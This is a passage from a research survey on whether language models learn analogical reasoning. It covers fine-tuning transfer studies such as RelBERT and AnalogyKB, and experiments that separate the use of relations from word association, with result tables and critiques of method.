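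Forty families of 30 pairs would be a practical compromise. BATS can supply 22 of them, and the experimenter would have to write or collect the other 18. The experiment would have five rounds. In each, the model trains on 32 families and is tested on the other eight as new relations, so every family is new once. Within each training family, 20 pairs are for training and 10 are for checking familiar relations. Before any removals for shared words, each round has 32 × 20 × 19 = 12,160 training items, 2,880 check items and 6,960 items with new relations. Because the rounds share much of their training data, the true standard error would be somewhat larger than the formula gives. Repeating the experiment with different groupings of families would show how much the result depends on the grouping.

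The gain is how much better the model scores than a second copy trained on shuffled pairs, a control that the BATS-to-SCAN experiment lacked. A gain on the check items alone would suggest that the model relies on stored rules. If it also gained on the new families, that would mean it had learned a way to use the first pair that works beyond the relations in its training.

These relations would be absent only from the fine-tuning data, because any language model's original training text contains many examples of capital cities and plurals, perhaps even BATS items. The 18 added families should therefore be relations that word lists seldom cover, such as a thing and what it protects against (umbrella:rain, vaccine:measles).

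## Training that does carry over to other analogy sets

Several teams have trained models on one set of word pairs or analogies and tested them on others. In some of these studies, scores rose on nearly every test, including SCAN. The BATS-to-SCAN result may still be correct, but training on single relations does sometimes help with other analogies.

### Teaching a model to compare relations

*Distilling Relation Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Ushio, Camacho-Collados and Schockaert, 2021) introduced RelBERT, a version of the language model RoBERTa that represents the relation between two words as a vector. RelBERT is trained only to give similar vectors to word pairs with the same relation, not to complete analogies. Ushio and colleagues tested it more widely in 2023.

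The program gets a vector for Paris:France by putting the pair into a sentence like "I discovered the relation between Paris and France: Paris is the ... of France", with a blank for the relation. RoBERTa produces a vector for each token, and the program averages all of them except the blank's.

The training objective is contrastive, which means that it compares a pair with both matching and non-matching pairs. Write a for the vector of one pair, p for the vector of another pair with the same relation, and n for the vector of a pair with a different relation. Training tries to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

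loss = −log [ e^(cos(a, p)/τ) / ( e^(cos(a, p)/τ) + Σ e^(cos(a, n)/τ) ) ]

The sum runs over all the non-matching pairs in the batch, and τ is a constant that Ushio and colleagues set to 0.5. Suppose a is duck:duckling, p is cat:kitten, and their cosine is 0.8. If two non-matching pairs have cosines of 0.6 and 0.2, the loss is 0.68. If training lowers the 0.6 to zero, the loss falls to 0.41. Raising the cosine between duck:duckling and cat:kitten would also reduce it.

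The training data came from SemEval-2012 Task 2. For each of its 79 relations, Ushio and colleagues took the ten most typical pairs as good examples and the ten least typical as bad ones. They used 80% of these pairs for training, including only about 630 good examples. The good examples include opposites, parts, causes and attributes, but no word forms or names of people or places.

RelBERT answers a multiple-choice question by picking the option whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the question pair's vector. The table gives percentages for the larger version of RelBERT, the untuned model it started from, and fastText. NELL-One and T-REX consist of facts about named people, places and organisations, such as which coach belongs to which team.

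| Set | Guessing | fastText | RoBERTa-large, untuned | RelBERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 20.0 | 47.1 | 40.6 | 73.3 |
| U2 | 23.6 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 67.5 |
| U4 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 49.8 | 63.0 |
| BATS | 25.0 | 70.7 | 69.9 | 80.9 |
| Google | 25.0 | 94.6 | 88.8 | 95.2 |
| SCAN | 2.5 | 21.7 | 12.1 | 27.2 |
| NELL-One | 14.3 | 59.8 | 38.2 | 65.8 |
| T-REX | 2.1 | 23.0 | 36.1 | 64.5 |

RelBERT outscored the untuned model on every set and more than doubled its score on SCAN. But it beat fastText on SCAN by only 5.5 points, even though the fastText method involved no training on relations, only a comparison of offsets. Three more training runs with different random seeds gave 25.9%, 27.0% and 29.1%, so the lead doesn't depend on one lucky run. It is still uncertain, because the 1,616 test questions come from at most 65 mappings and so are far from independent.

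### How much of the gain came from training?

To test the untuned model, Ushio and colleagues put the words from each option into the sentence "A is to B what C is to D" and chose the option that gave the most probable sentence. RelBERT's answers were chosen by a different method, so the table shows the combined effect of the training and the change in method.

The 2021 paper tested RoBERTa with the vector method but without fine-tuning, and Ushio and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning was critical for good results. The paper also reports scores for untuned RoBERTa when the researchers used a few practice questions from each set to adjust how they scored sentences. With this adjustment, RoBERTa got 78.4% on BATS, compared with 78.8% for the 2021 version of RelBERT. On the SAT questions, RoBERTa got 53.4% and RelBERT got 70.6%. Much of RelBERT's apparent gain on BATS may come from a better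 way of reading out answers, but its gain on the SAT questions is too large for that to explain. There is no such comparison for SCAN.

RelBERT had its largest lead over fastText on BATS's questions about word meaning (72.4% to 34.0%), but those questions draw on the same SemEval material, so BATS also deserves less weight here.

Ushio and colleagues also gave standard BERT the same contrastive training, and it scored 23.7% on SCAN, compared with 14.5% for untuned BERT. So when training on BATS lowered BERT's SCAN score in the 2022 experiment, it cannot have been because BERT is generally unable to benefit from training on single relations. The starting model does matter, though. Across nine analogy sets, the trained BERT averaged 45.0%, compared with 59.0% for a RoBERTa model of the same class.

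### Leaving relations out of the training data

If RelBERT had learned a separate rule for each relation, it should do very badly on any relation left out of its training data. Ushio and colleagues retrained the smaller version of RelBERT five times, leaving out a different relation each time, and measured how well a classifier could identify the missing relation from RelBERT's vectors. The table shows the change in F1, in points, compared with training on all the relations. The columns are five collections of labelled word pairs, and a dash means the paper gives no figure for that relation.

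| Relation left out | BLESS | CogALexV | EVALution | K&H+N | ROOT09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a kind of | +0.4 | −3.1 | +1.0 | – | −0.5 |
| Is part of | +0.3 | +5.8 | −4.3 | +3.1 | – |
| Has the attribute | −0.8 | – | −1.0 | – | – |
| Is the opposite of | – | −7.7 | −1.6 | – | – |
| Means the same as | – | −3.2 | −3.5 | – | – |

Most of the changes are small, and some are improvements. Opposites in CogALexV suffered most. (The paper's text states that results for synonyms improved, but its own figures show a fall in both collections.)

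This is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because the classifier was trained on labelled pairs that included the relation RelBERT had missed. RelBERT's vectors must still contain information that separates, say, opposites from synonyms, but the classifier needed labelled examples to use it.

The analogy sets are a stricter test, because RelBERT answers those questions without a classifier. Its training data had no word forms, yet the larger version got 90.0% of the word-form questions in BATS right. The data also had no named people or places, yet RelBERT's scores on NELL-One and T-REX rose by about 28 points. Several hundred pairs like furniture:chair and tragedy:tears can't have taught it who coaches which team. Ushio and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa already had this knowledge and that the training made it easier to extract, which fits the results well.

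### A small, varied set beat much larger ones

The choice of training data made a large difference even when the objective stayed the same. Ushio and colleagues trained the smaller RoBERTa on four datasets in turn, including ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts (for example, bottles are made of plastic). The table below gives accuracies in percent. The first row is for the untuned model, which again chose answers by sentence probability.

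| Training data | Relations | Average pairs per relation | SAT | BATS | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 36.4 | 61.8 | 10.6 |
| SemEval-2012 Task 2 | 89 | 15 | 59.9 | 70.3 | 25.9 |
| ConceptNet | 28 | 20,824 | 44.9 | 62.0 | 21.8 |
| T-REX | 721 | 1,767 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 19.6 |
| NELL-One | 31 | 177 | 36.1 | 45.5 | 14.9 |

(The 89 relations in the SemEval data are the 79 narrow ones and the ten families they belong to.)

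SemEval, by far the smallest dataset, gave the best results on all three tests. It even did better than the ConceptNet data on questions taken from ConceptNet, 39.8% compared with 22.7%. The number of relations can't be the whole reason, since T-REX has eight times as many. But T-REX consists entirely of facts about named things, whereas the SemEval relations range from tools and their users to signs and what they stand for.

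After training on T-REX or NELL-One, the model scored lower on BATS and higher on SCAN than the untuned model. This is the reverse of the 2022 result, where BATS scores rose and SCAN scores fell. Which score rises and which falls evidently depends on the training data, so the opposite changes are poor evidence that the two sets require inherently conflicting skills.

### Comparing differences between words

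Petersen and van der Plas made a similar comparison in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*, but they kept the data fixed and varied the objective. They had 4,930 items, half of them true analogies and half false. Their most successful method relies on the same assumption as the vector offset method, that A − B should point the same way as C − D. BERT processes the two pairs separately, and the loss for each item is

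- 1 − cos(A − B, C − D) if the analogy is true
- max(0, cos(A − B, C − D)) if it is false

Training therefore makes the two differences closer to parallel in true analogies and pushes the angle between them towards 90 degrees or more in false ones. The cross-subject version used A − C and B − D instead. A third version was an ordinary classifier that received all four words at once and learned to label the item true or false.

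The researchers tested all three on held-out items and on an analogy set that psychologists built for a study of college students. None of the psychologists' items were in the training data. Items on both tests have two possible answers, so guessing would score .50.

| Version | Held-out items, before | Held-out items, after | Psychologists' set, before | Psychologists' set, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
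| A − B against C − D | .52 | .72 | .53 | .69 |
| A − C against B − D | .49 | .52 | .34 | .45 |
| Ordinary classifier | – | .66 | – | .52 |

The ordinary classifier did fairly well on held-out items but scored close to chance on the new set, although it had trained on the same analogies as the first version. Because it took all four words together as input, it may have learned which words tend to appear in true items, as the classifiers of Levy and colleagues did. The first version classifies an item by comparing one pair with the other, which makes that shortcut harder to use.

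A score of .69 is still modest. People averaged about .84, and fastText scored .70 with no training on analogies. BERT also improved more on near analogies (from .53 to .75) than on far ones (from .52 to .62). It did slightly better than fastText (.58) on far analogies, but the set is small and most of the changes within such subgroups were not statistically significant.

The results on held-out items need more caution, because SCAN supplied 63% of the data and its words recur across the split. Suppose BERT trains on two items from the solar system and the atom, and learns them perfectly:

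sun − planet = nucleus − electron

sun − gravity = nucleus − electromagnetism

Subtracting the first line from the second gives planet − gravity = electron − electromagnetism. This is a third item from the same mapping, and BERT would now get it right without having trained on it. Real training is less exact, because it aligns only the directions of the differences and because BERT's vector for a word changes with the word beside it. Still, a high score on held-out SCAN items could come largely from mappings that BERT had already trained on.

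BERT's judgements of single items fit this suspicion. Accuracy rose by 30 points on SCAN but by only seven on each of the three exam sets, whose questions don't come from shared mappings. But when BERT had to choose between a true and a false analogy shown side by side, it improved about as much on the exam sets (.63 to .82 on SAT, .71 to .83 on U2 and .71 to .84 on U4) as on SCAN (.70 to .85). Repeated words therefore can't explain all the learning. On the exam questions, BERT seems to have become better at ranking analogies without learning the threshold that separates true from false.

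### AnalogyKB and the BATS condition

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger training set. Their paper, *ANALOGYKB*, describes about a million word pairs taken from ConceptNet and Wikidata, a database of facts connected to Wikipedia. Some of its analogies use one relation twice, as in up:down::high:low. Others combine two similar relations, as in Tim Cook:Apple::Joe Biden:USA, which matches the head of a company with the head of a country. A language model proposed these similar relations, and 103 of them remained after automatic filtering and human checks.

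In one experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained BERT and GPT-2 on 1,500 items from AnalogyKB, using the set-up of the BATS-to-SCAN study, including its "If A is like B" sentence and scoring method. The table shows the results on SCAN, with MRR as a decimal. E-KAR, the set from Chinese civil service exams, supplied 800 training items.

| Training data | BERT, right answer first | BERT, MRR | GPT-2, right answer first | GPT-2, MRR |
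|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9% | .044 | 2.0% | .057 |
| BATS | 0.4% | .019 | 1.1% | .022 |
| E-KAR | 1.5% | .043 | 2.4% | .054 |
| AnalogyKB, one relation used twice | 4.0% | .074 | 4.0% | .055 |
| AnalogyKB, both kinds | 6.2% | .104 | 5.1% | .064 |

After training on both kinds of AnalogyKB item, BERT's MRR more than doubled, and it ranked the right word first on about 28 of SCAN's 449 items, compared with four before training. GPT-2 improved less. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because AnalogyKB contains few metaphors or scientific analogies, and only 2.67% of SCAN's items can be formed from its pairs.

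The evidence that training on BATS lowers scores on SCAN almost certainly comes from a single experiment. Petersen and colleagues cite the BATS row in their survey as a second finding, but its MRRs, and those of the untrained models, are identical to the ones Czinczoll and colleagues published two years earlier. That experiment tested BATS training only on SCAN, so it doesn't show that such training harms performance on other semantic sets.

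Yuan and colleagues also report that the original BATS training set had 1,500 items, although the training pairs could have formed 47,600. If they are right, the models trained on each answer only about four times, not 136, and repetition of the answers is less likely to have caused the fall.

BATS items do no harm when they appear only in a model's prompt. Yuan and colleagues gave InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, eight examples before each SCAN item, without changing its parameters. Examples from BATS raised its MRR from .158 to .214, and examples from AnalogyKB raised it to .328.

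### Gains of 44 to 63 points

The largest gains in the same paper come from T5-large, a model with 770 million parameters. Yuan and colleagues trained it on a million AnalogyKB items and had it produce the fourth word for 100 questions from each test. Three people judged whether each answer made a sound analogy.

| Test | Untrained | One relation used twice | Both kinds of analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
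| E-KAR | 13% | 42% | 57% |
| U4 | 17% | 63% | 80% |
| SAT | 8% | 37% | 64% |

The gains are 44, 63 and 56 points. Some of this must come from practising the task itself. T5's original training was to fill in missing stretches of text, and the copy with no analogy training, which gets 8% on the SAT questions, may be failing to interpret the prompt "A is to B as C is to". Practice can't explain the difference of 15 to 27 points between the last two columns, because both trained versions had practised the same format. That difference came from adding analogies between different but similar relations.

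T5 may also have benefited from training on the word pairs used in the test. Yuan and colleagues checked that no test question was in the training data. But AnalogyKB contains both pairs from 34.7% of the SAT questions and 41.5% of the U4 questions, under the same relation or matching relations, so the training data may have included many of these pairs in other combinations. In that case, only the combinations would have been new, which is the least demanding kind of train-test split. The amount of data also mattered. With 100,000 training items instead of a million, T5 scored 25% on the SAT questions.

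Transfer was less clear on multiple-choice questions, where most of the benefit appeared only after the model was also trained on questions like those in the test. RoBERTa-large averaged 77% across six sets when trained on 10,000 AnalogyKB items and then on a small number of practice questions from the tests. It averaged 60% with only the practice questions and 61% with only AnalogyKB. The AnalogyKB-only model scored 50% on U2 and 46% on U4, no better than the untuned RoBERTa-large in the RelBERT comparison.

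Yuan and colleagues included a control that used random pairs in place of analogies. After that training and the same practice questions, the model averaged only 30%, which confirms that extra training in the question format was not enough. However, the control isn't a fair measure of what true analogies add, because the answers marked correct in its data were random, which teaches a model to ignore the question.

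### Training studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer studies clarify what training changes inside a model, but none repeats the BATS-to-SCAN comparison. Gawin (2025), in *Relational Schemata in BERT Are Inducible, Not Emergent*, fine-tuned BERT to sort 3,600 ConceptNet pairs into three broad types of relation. On pairs outside the training data, accuracy was 90% after fine-tuning, compared with 79% for a simple classifier using the untuned model's vectors. Pairs with the same type of relation had similar vectors only after fine-tuning. This supports the view that BERT already holds information about relations and that training organises it. The relations were the same in training and testing, so the study isn't evidence of transfer to new ones.

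Liu and colleagues adjusted GloVe vectors so that the four words of an analogy came closer to satisfying D = B − A + C. They trained on 123,454 analogies made from 4,422 word pairs, excluding the pairs used for evaluation. The adjusted vectors better predicted the answers that people and language models gave to other problems, and how highly people rated those answers. Training on offsets can therefore carry over to new pairs and to human judgements, at least for four-term analogies.

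Transfer may also depend on how a model is trained. *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes small transformers, the type of network that BERT and GPT-2 belong to, trained from scratch on invented facts. The models first learned the facts, then how to combine them, and only later how to match things in one system with their counterparts in another. Whether they reached that last stage depended heavily on the data and on settings such as weight decay, which keeps parameters small during training. Larger models did not always do better. If fine-tuning is similarly sensitive, a failed attempt with one set of settings is weak evidence of what a model could learn.

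Current research often uses "analogy" in a broader sense. In *Self-supervised Analogical Learning using Language Models*, Zhou, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained models to apply solutions from problems they could solve to similar but rarer ones. Results on several general reasoning tests improved by 2% to 20%. This transfer is more useful than a better SCAN score, but it doesn't show whether practice on word analogies would have the same effect.

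### Why some training carries over

The content of the training data is the best-supported explanation for why BERT's score on SCAN fell after training on BATS but rose after training on AnalogyKB. The model, the sentence and the scoring were the same in both cases, and the training sets were apparently of equal size. The comparison also weakens the idea that the words "is like" caused the fall, because AnalogyKB's single-relation items also put unlike things into that sentence, as in "If up is like down", and BERT still improved.

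The cause could be that half of the items in BATS concern word forms, or that it has only 40 relations. The word forms seem more likely to me, because NELL-One has even fewer relations and training on it was followed by a higher score on SCAN. However, that training used a different objective and a different way of choosing answers.

The training objective also matters, as the failure of Petersen and van der Plas's ordinary classifier shows. Training a model to compare one pair with another seems to give it less opportunity to rely on individual words. This kind of training isn't essential, since BERT and T5 also improved when trained to predict the missing word.

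The answer format probably affects how much a model improves more than whether it improves. BERT improved on SCAN both when it chose among options and when it had to produce the word, but even after the best training it produced the right word only 6% of the time.

All of these tests score one relation at a time, even when the items come from SCAN. The studies are therefore good evidence that training can improve how models compare single relations, including some not in the training data. They don't test whether a model can fit several matches into one consistent mapping.

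## Whether models use the relation or only word association

A model can answer tarantula:spider::bee:? with "insect" by using the relation in the first pair, that a tarantula is a kind of spider, and applying it to "bee". It can also take an association shortcut, ignoring the first pair and giving a word that goes with "bee". Both methods produce the right answer, so accuracy alone doesn't show which one the model used. The gains in the training studies are also ambiguous, because a model could improve on a new analogy set by getting better at either method.

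### Insect, hive or yellow

Psychologists can separate use of the relation from word association by changing the wrong answers. *Differential effects of semantic distance, distractor salience, and relations in verbal analogy* (Jones, Kmiecik and colleagues, 2022) used questions with one right and one wrong option and varied how tempting the wrong one was. For the bee question, the wrong option is sometimes "hive", which is more closely associated with "bee" than "insect" is, and sometimes "yellow", which is less closely associated. A solver that only follows association will correctly choose "insect" over "yellow" but wrongly choose "hive" over "insect". A solver that uses the relation will choose "insect" both times.

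The set has 60 stems (the first three words of a question), with 20 for each of three types of relation. Categorical pairs link a thing to its category, causal pairs link a cause to its effect (fracture:cast), and compositional pairs link an ingredient or material to what people make from it (oatmeal:cookie). Half of the analogies are near and half are far, such as wrench:tool::sad:mood. The words are all familiar ones that people typically learn before the age of 14, so vocabulary should matter little. This is the psychologists' set that Petersen and van der Plas used to test BERT in *Can language models learn analogical reasoning?*

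The 241 participants, all American undergraduates, each answered all 60 stems but saw only one of the two wrong options per stem, so nobody saw "insect", "hive" and "yellow" together. The tempting option lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on near analogies and 15.4 on far ones. The effect was smallest for categorical relations, where accuracy fell from 94% to 89%. Causal relations were the hardest.

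These gaps give a rough estimate of how often the students followed association. Suppose a student answers a share p of the questions by picking the word more closely associated with the third word, and answers the rest in a way that association doesn't affect, with accuracy r. The student's accuracy is then

- p + (1 − p)r when the wrong option is like "yellow"
- (1 − p)r when the wrong option is like "hive"

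The difference is p, whatever the value of r. On this simple model, the students followed association on about 7% of the near questions and 15% of the far ones. A solver that only followed association would show a difference of 100 points.

A small gap doesn't prove that the solver used the relation, because there are other shortcuts. A solver could get the bee question right by picking the option most like the second word, since "insect" resembles "spider" more than "hive" does. That works less well on far analogies, where "mood" has little in common with "tool". But Jones and colleagues point out that the relations in their far analogies also match less exactly. In flour:tortilla::silk:tie, the first relation is between an ingredient and a food, and the second is between a fabric and a garment. Either difference could explain why people found the far questions harder.

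People seem to rely on word association partly because they miss the relation. In *Various sources of distraction during analogical reasoning*, Kucwaj, Ociepka and Chuderski (2022) gave young adults four-term analogies with several kinds of wrong answer. Words related in meaning to the third word distracted them most. Wrong answers based on a relation or a shared category had a mild effect, and those based on appearance had none. Reasoning ability, measured on tasks with little verbal content, explained most of the differences between people. The researchers concluded that people pick a distractor mainly because they fail to work out the relation.

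### GPT-3 on questions written for people

A language model has matched people on questions like these without any training on analogies. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on four sets of word analogies for which they had human results. For each question, they counted the option GPT-3 gave the highest probability as its answer.

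GPT-3 matched or beat people on two of the sets, the 80-question UCLA Verbal Analogy Test and 200 questions from a 1980 study by Robert Sternberg and Georgia Nigro. On the 374 SAT questions, it beat the estimated average for high school students taking the exam. On the questions by Jones and colleagues, it scored slightly below the undergraduates but within their range, and it did worse on far analogies than on near ones, as the undergraduates had.

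Some of these questions are hard to answer by association. The UCLA test includes love:hate::rich:?, with the options "poor" and "wealthy", and rob:steal::cry:?, with the options "weep" and "laugh". In each question, both options are associated with the third word, and only the first pair shows whether the answer should be an opposite or a synonym. These two kinds of question make up half of the test, and a solver that ignored the first pair could not do well on both. The other half is weaker evidence that a model uses the relation. In vegetable:cabbage::insect:?, the options are "beetle" and "frog", and anyone who knows that a frog isn't an insect can answer without the first pair.

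GPT-3's results therefore suggest that it used the first pair on at least some questions. They don't show how often, because the total score combines questions that need the first pair with questions that don't. An equal total also doesn't mean that GPT-3 and the students solved the same questions in the same way.

### Taking away the first pair

A more direct test for the shortcut is to remove the first pair and see which questions a model can still answer. Johnson, ter Veen and colleagues did this with eight models in *Do large language models solve verbal analogies like children do?* (2025). They compared the models with children because young children are known to answer by association. Asked to complete "horse belongs to stable like chicken belongs to", a four-year-old may say "egg", whereas an older child will probably say "chicken coop". Eye-tracking studies have found that children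 up to about eight look first at the third word and sometimes ignore the first pair.

The questions came from a Dutch online learning platform, where 14,006 children aged 7 to 12 had answered 872 analogies. Johnson and colleagues removed 17 flawed ones, which left 855. Each question has five options, all associated with the third term. For example, the options for tripping:falling::picking up:? are "clean", "junk", "mess", "room" and "thrift store".

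When given the full question, all eight models did at least as well as the children on average, and the best three did about as well as adults. Johnson and colleagues then gave the models only the third word and the options. For each model, they removed the questions it had answered correctly in this reduced form and recalculated its score on the rest. The table shows the results in percent; guessing would score 20%. The last column gives the score of 12-year-olds on the questions that remained for each model.

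| Model | Full question | Third word only | Full question, remaining items | 12-year-olds, same items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86 | 60 | 80 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 58 | 76 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84 | 62 | 73 | 40 |
| Aya | 67 | 49 | 54 | 49 |
| XLM-V | 59 | 28 | 51 | 55 |
| Command-R | 57 | 42 | 50 | 53 |
| RobBERT | 56 | 29 | 51 | 54 |
| GPT-3 | 55 | 31 | 47 | 52 |

Every model's score fell on the remaining questions. Four of the eight models now scored below the 12-year-olds, while the best three still scored far above them. Johnson and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on association, as young children do, but that association doesn't fully explain the models' success.

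The control does not fully support the first part of that conclusion, because a model that can answer a question from the third word alone may still use the first pair when it is given. Adults who saw only the third word also chose the right option 57% of the time, so many of the questions can be answered without the first pair. This is a flaw in the test for people as well as models, and an example of what Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness.

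The remaining questions are more informative, because each model got all of them wrong without the first pair. Claude answered 80% of them correctly when it was given the pair, which accounts for about 32 of the 86 points in its total score. The other 54 points come from questions it could answer with or without the pair, and the experiment can't show whether it used the relation to answer them. Some of the 32 points may also be due to chance, since the options appeared in random order and a model that guessed again would get about a fifth of the remaining questions right.

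The same arithmetic shows that the first pair could also turn a right answer into a wrong one. RobBERT, a Dutch version of BERT, answered 29% of the questions correctly from the third word alone, but it got only about two-thirds of those right when given the full question.

The children's scores on the remaining questions are consistent with the youngest relying on association. Seven-year-olds scored between 10% and 25%, sometimes well below chance, as one would expect if association led them to a wrong option. The comparison between children and models isn't quite even, because Johnson and colleagues set questions aside according to what each model could answer without the first pair. The children never answered these reduced questions.

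The models' mistakes are also weak evidence against the association shortcut. If models and children followed the same associations, they should often choose the same wrong options, but they rarely did. However, a model that learned from text may have different associations from a Dutch eight-year-old. The mistakes of GPT-4o and Gemini were somewhat closer to those of adults, although only about four adults answered each question.

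Some models are not misled by the most tempting word associations. Tempting wrong options made questions harder for the children and for seven of the eight models, but not for Claude, which also did equally well on near and far analogies. Johnson and colleagues note a similar result for the BERT model that Petersen and van der Plas had trained to compare pairs. Its accuracy on the questions by Jones and colleagues did not seem to depend on whether the wrong option was like "hive" or like "yellow".

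### When every option has the right relation

Another approach is to make every option a correct analogy in the usual sense and see which one a model prefers. *From Prototypical to Relational* (Das and Balke, 2025) has 1,210 questions of this kind. In one, the given pair is Washington:United States and the options are Seoul:South Korea, Moroni:Comoros, Kingstown:Saint Vincent and Ottawa:Canada. All four options pair a capital with its country, so a model can't use that relation to choose between them.

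To define a best answer, Das and Balke used the other relations that link the two words of a pair. London is the capital of England, for example, but also its largest city and its financial centre. They had GPT-4.1 list such relations for 584 pairs, using sentences from Wikipedia, and got an average of about five and a half per pair. They then had it choose the most and least important relations from small groups. The score of a relation is

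s = P(chosen as most important) − P(chosen as least important) + φ

where φ is a constant greater than 1 that keeps the score positive. For each relation that an option shares with the question pair, they multiplied the relation's two scores, one from each pair. The option with the highest sum of these products is the best answer by "relational overlap".

Das and Balke also marked the same questions with two other answer keys. The relational overlap key picks the option whose words occur in the most similar Wikipedia sentences, and the typicality key picks the most typical example of the relation. For the question about Washington, the first gives Seoul and the second gives Ottawa, which ChatGPT also chose. The table shows the percentage of answers from four models that matched each key when the models received only the question. Guessing would give 25%.

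| Model | Relational overlap | Similar sentences | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 29.6 | 39.8 | 41.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 | 41.8 | 46.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.2 | 48.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 29.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

Giving the models the question pair's relations and telling them to look for overlap made little difference. The best result on that key, from the smaller Llama 3 8B, was 36.1%. Das and Balke conclude that the models rely on typical examples and similar contexts instead of reasoning about relations in detail.

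The results show that the models prefer well-known examples. They are weaker evidence that the models ignore relations, because a model that chose Ottawa could still have recognised "capital of". It isn't obvious that Seoul is a better answer, and Das and Balke compared the models with their three keys, not with the choices people make. The overlap key may also favour pairs with long lists of relations, because they have more chances to share a relation and every score is positive, so each additional shared relation raises the sum. The length of the list depends partly on how much Wikipedia says about the two places, which is irrelevant to the analogy. GPT-4.1's rankings agreed fairly well with those of seven experts (0.79), but that check covered only 12 pairs of countries and capitals.

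Das and Balke also asked the models to explain their choices, and the explanations often left out the relation that mattered. For a pair linked by "capital of", the explanation might be that two places were near each other or had similar cultures. Every option in these questions shares the main relation with the question pair, so the model's choice was an acceptable analogy, but the reason it gave was wrong.

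This counts against treating a right choice as proof that a model identified the relation. But an explanation is also poor evidence of how the model reached its answer, because the model writes it after choosing and may give a plausible reason that had no part in the choice. A model could use the relation to choose and then explain the choice wrongly, or guess correctly and then give the right explanation. Das and Balke also don't separate the explanations for choices that matched a key from those for choices that didn't, so their account can't show whether models chose better when they named the relation.

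### People take shortcuts too

People may rely on association more than tests with fixed options suggest, though all of these studies treat it as a departure from proper analogical reasoning. In 2020 Joshua Peterson, Dawn Chen and Thomas Griffiths analysed 26,265 answers people gave to 846 four-term problems without answer options. They compared the vector offset method, which psychologists call the parallelogram model, with simpler rules such as picking a word similar to the third word. The offset method predicted the most common answers fairly well, but the simpler rules explained people's answers as a whole better. They concluded that the parallelogram model may not describe how people produce analogies.

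Liu and colleagues, a group that also includes Griffiths, suggested another explanation. People may recognize a good analogy but have trouble thinking of one, so they settle for a word that comes to mind easily. To test this, Liu and colleagues gave the same 846 problems to six language models. Each model answered every problem ten times in each of four wordings, for 240 answers per problem and 203,040 in total.

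Liu and colleagues then recruited 390 people to rate how similar the relation in the second pair was to the relation in the first, on a scale from 1 to 7. The raters judged answers to the problems from SemEval-2012 Task 2, excluding any answer that only one person or one model had given. Five of the six models got slightly higher average ratings than people did: GPT-5-mini by 0.18 points, o4-mini by 0.17, Qwen3-235B by 0.15, DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.13 and Gemma-3-27B by 0.08. Qwen3-32B did no better than people.

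The models' best answers included some that nobody in the earlier study had given. For enigma:puzzlement::explosion:?, models produced "shock", which raters scored at 6.38, compared with 5.62 for "chaos", the best human answer. Of the 1,869 rated answers that came only from models, 217 scored higher than the best human answer to the same problem.

But the models' lead disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answer to each problem. No model was then significantly better than people, and Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B were slightly worse. The most common answer made up 64% of people's answers and 85% of the models'. The models' advantage therefore came mainly from consistency, since people gave many more unusual and weak answers. Part of this difference may come from the sampling settings, which prevented the four open models from choosing very improbable words.

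The ratings help explain the contrast with the 2020 study. The models' lead was larger on problems where their answers fitted the offset better than people's did, and if anything smaller where their answers were closer to the third word than people's were. Yet closeness to the third word still better predicted, on average, which words people and models produced. So the parallelogram model may describe what makes an analogy good without fully describing how people or models find one.

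The averages also make the offset method look worse than it is. Liu and colleagues used each rule to rank a vocabulary of 2.2 million words, then measured how far down the actual answer appeared. The lowest-ranked 1% of answers accounted for half of the offset method's average rank for people and 80% for models. Among the highest-ranked candidates, the offset method did better than closeness to the third word.

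If people use shortcuts, a model that uses them isn't necessarily reasoning less well than people do. But matching people's scores doesn't show that a model reasons with relations, because people may have reached some of their own answers by association. The human average is a useful standard only on questions where the shortcut fails. The undergraduates tested by Jones and colleagues still did well on those questions, scoring 89% on categorical relations. People can evidently use the relation when association would mislead them, even if they don't always do so. A model has to do the same before its success on easier questions is strong evidence that it reasons with relations.

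### How relations appear inside a model

Experiments with altered questions can show that the first pair changed an answer, but not what information the model used from that pair. To find out, researchers examine the vectors that the model computes as it processes a prompt. A language model updates each token's vector in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the model use the vectors of earlier tokens.

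Language models may represent relations as offsets between word vectors, as Word2vec does for some grammatical relations. Liu and colleagues tested this in the four open models by measuring how nearly parallel the two offsets in each analogy were, using the models' internal vectors for the words. This measure predicted people's ratings much less well than it did with GloVe's vectors. The standardised effect was 0.193 for GloVe, 0.094 for Gemma-3-27B, and about 0.03 to 0.04 for the other three. Using the vectors that the words had inside the full analogy made the prediction weaker still. The models' answers fit the parallelogram better than people's do, but there is little sign that the models compute them that way. The models could still represent relations in a form that this measure misses.

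Work on function vectors has found one such form. Two 2023 papers, one by Roee Hendel and colleagues and one by Eric Todd and colleagues, showed that when a prompt contains several examples of a task, such as words followed by their opposites, a model forms a compact vector that represents the task. Adding that vector while the model processes a new prompt can make it perform the task without the examples. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a vector and a relation, because it shows that changing the vector can change the model's answers.

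Function vectors therefore show that a model can hold a relation separately from the words that illustrated it, as a solver must do to apply a known relation to a new word. But a vector that means "give the opposite" could also be one of the forty stored rules described earlier, which a solver would choose between. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds that research on these vectors mostly covers simple tasks and looks for the vectors without examining how models use them in harder reasoning.

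### Finding the relation and applying it

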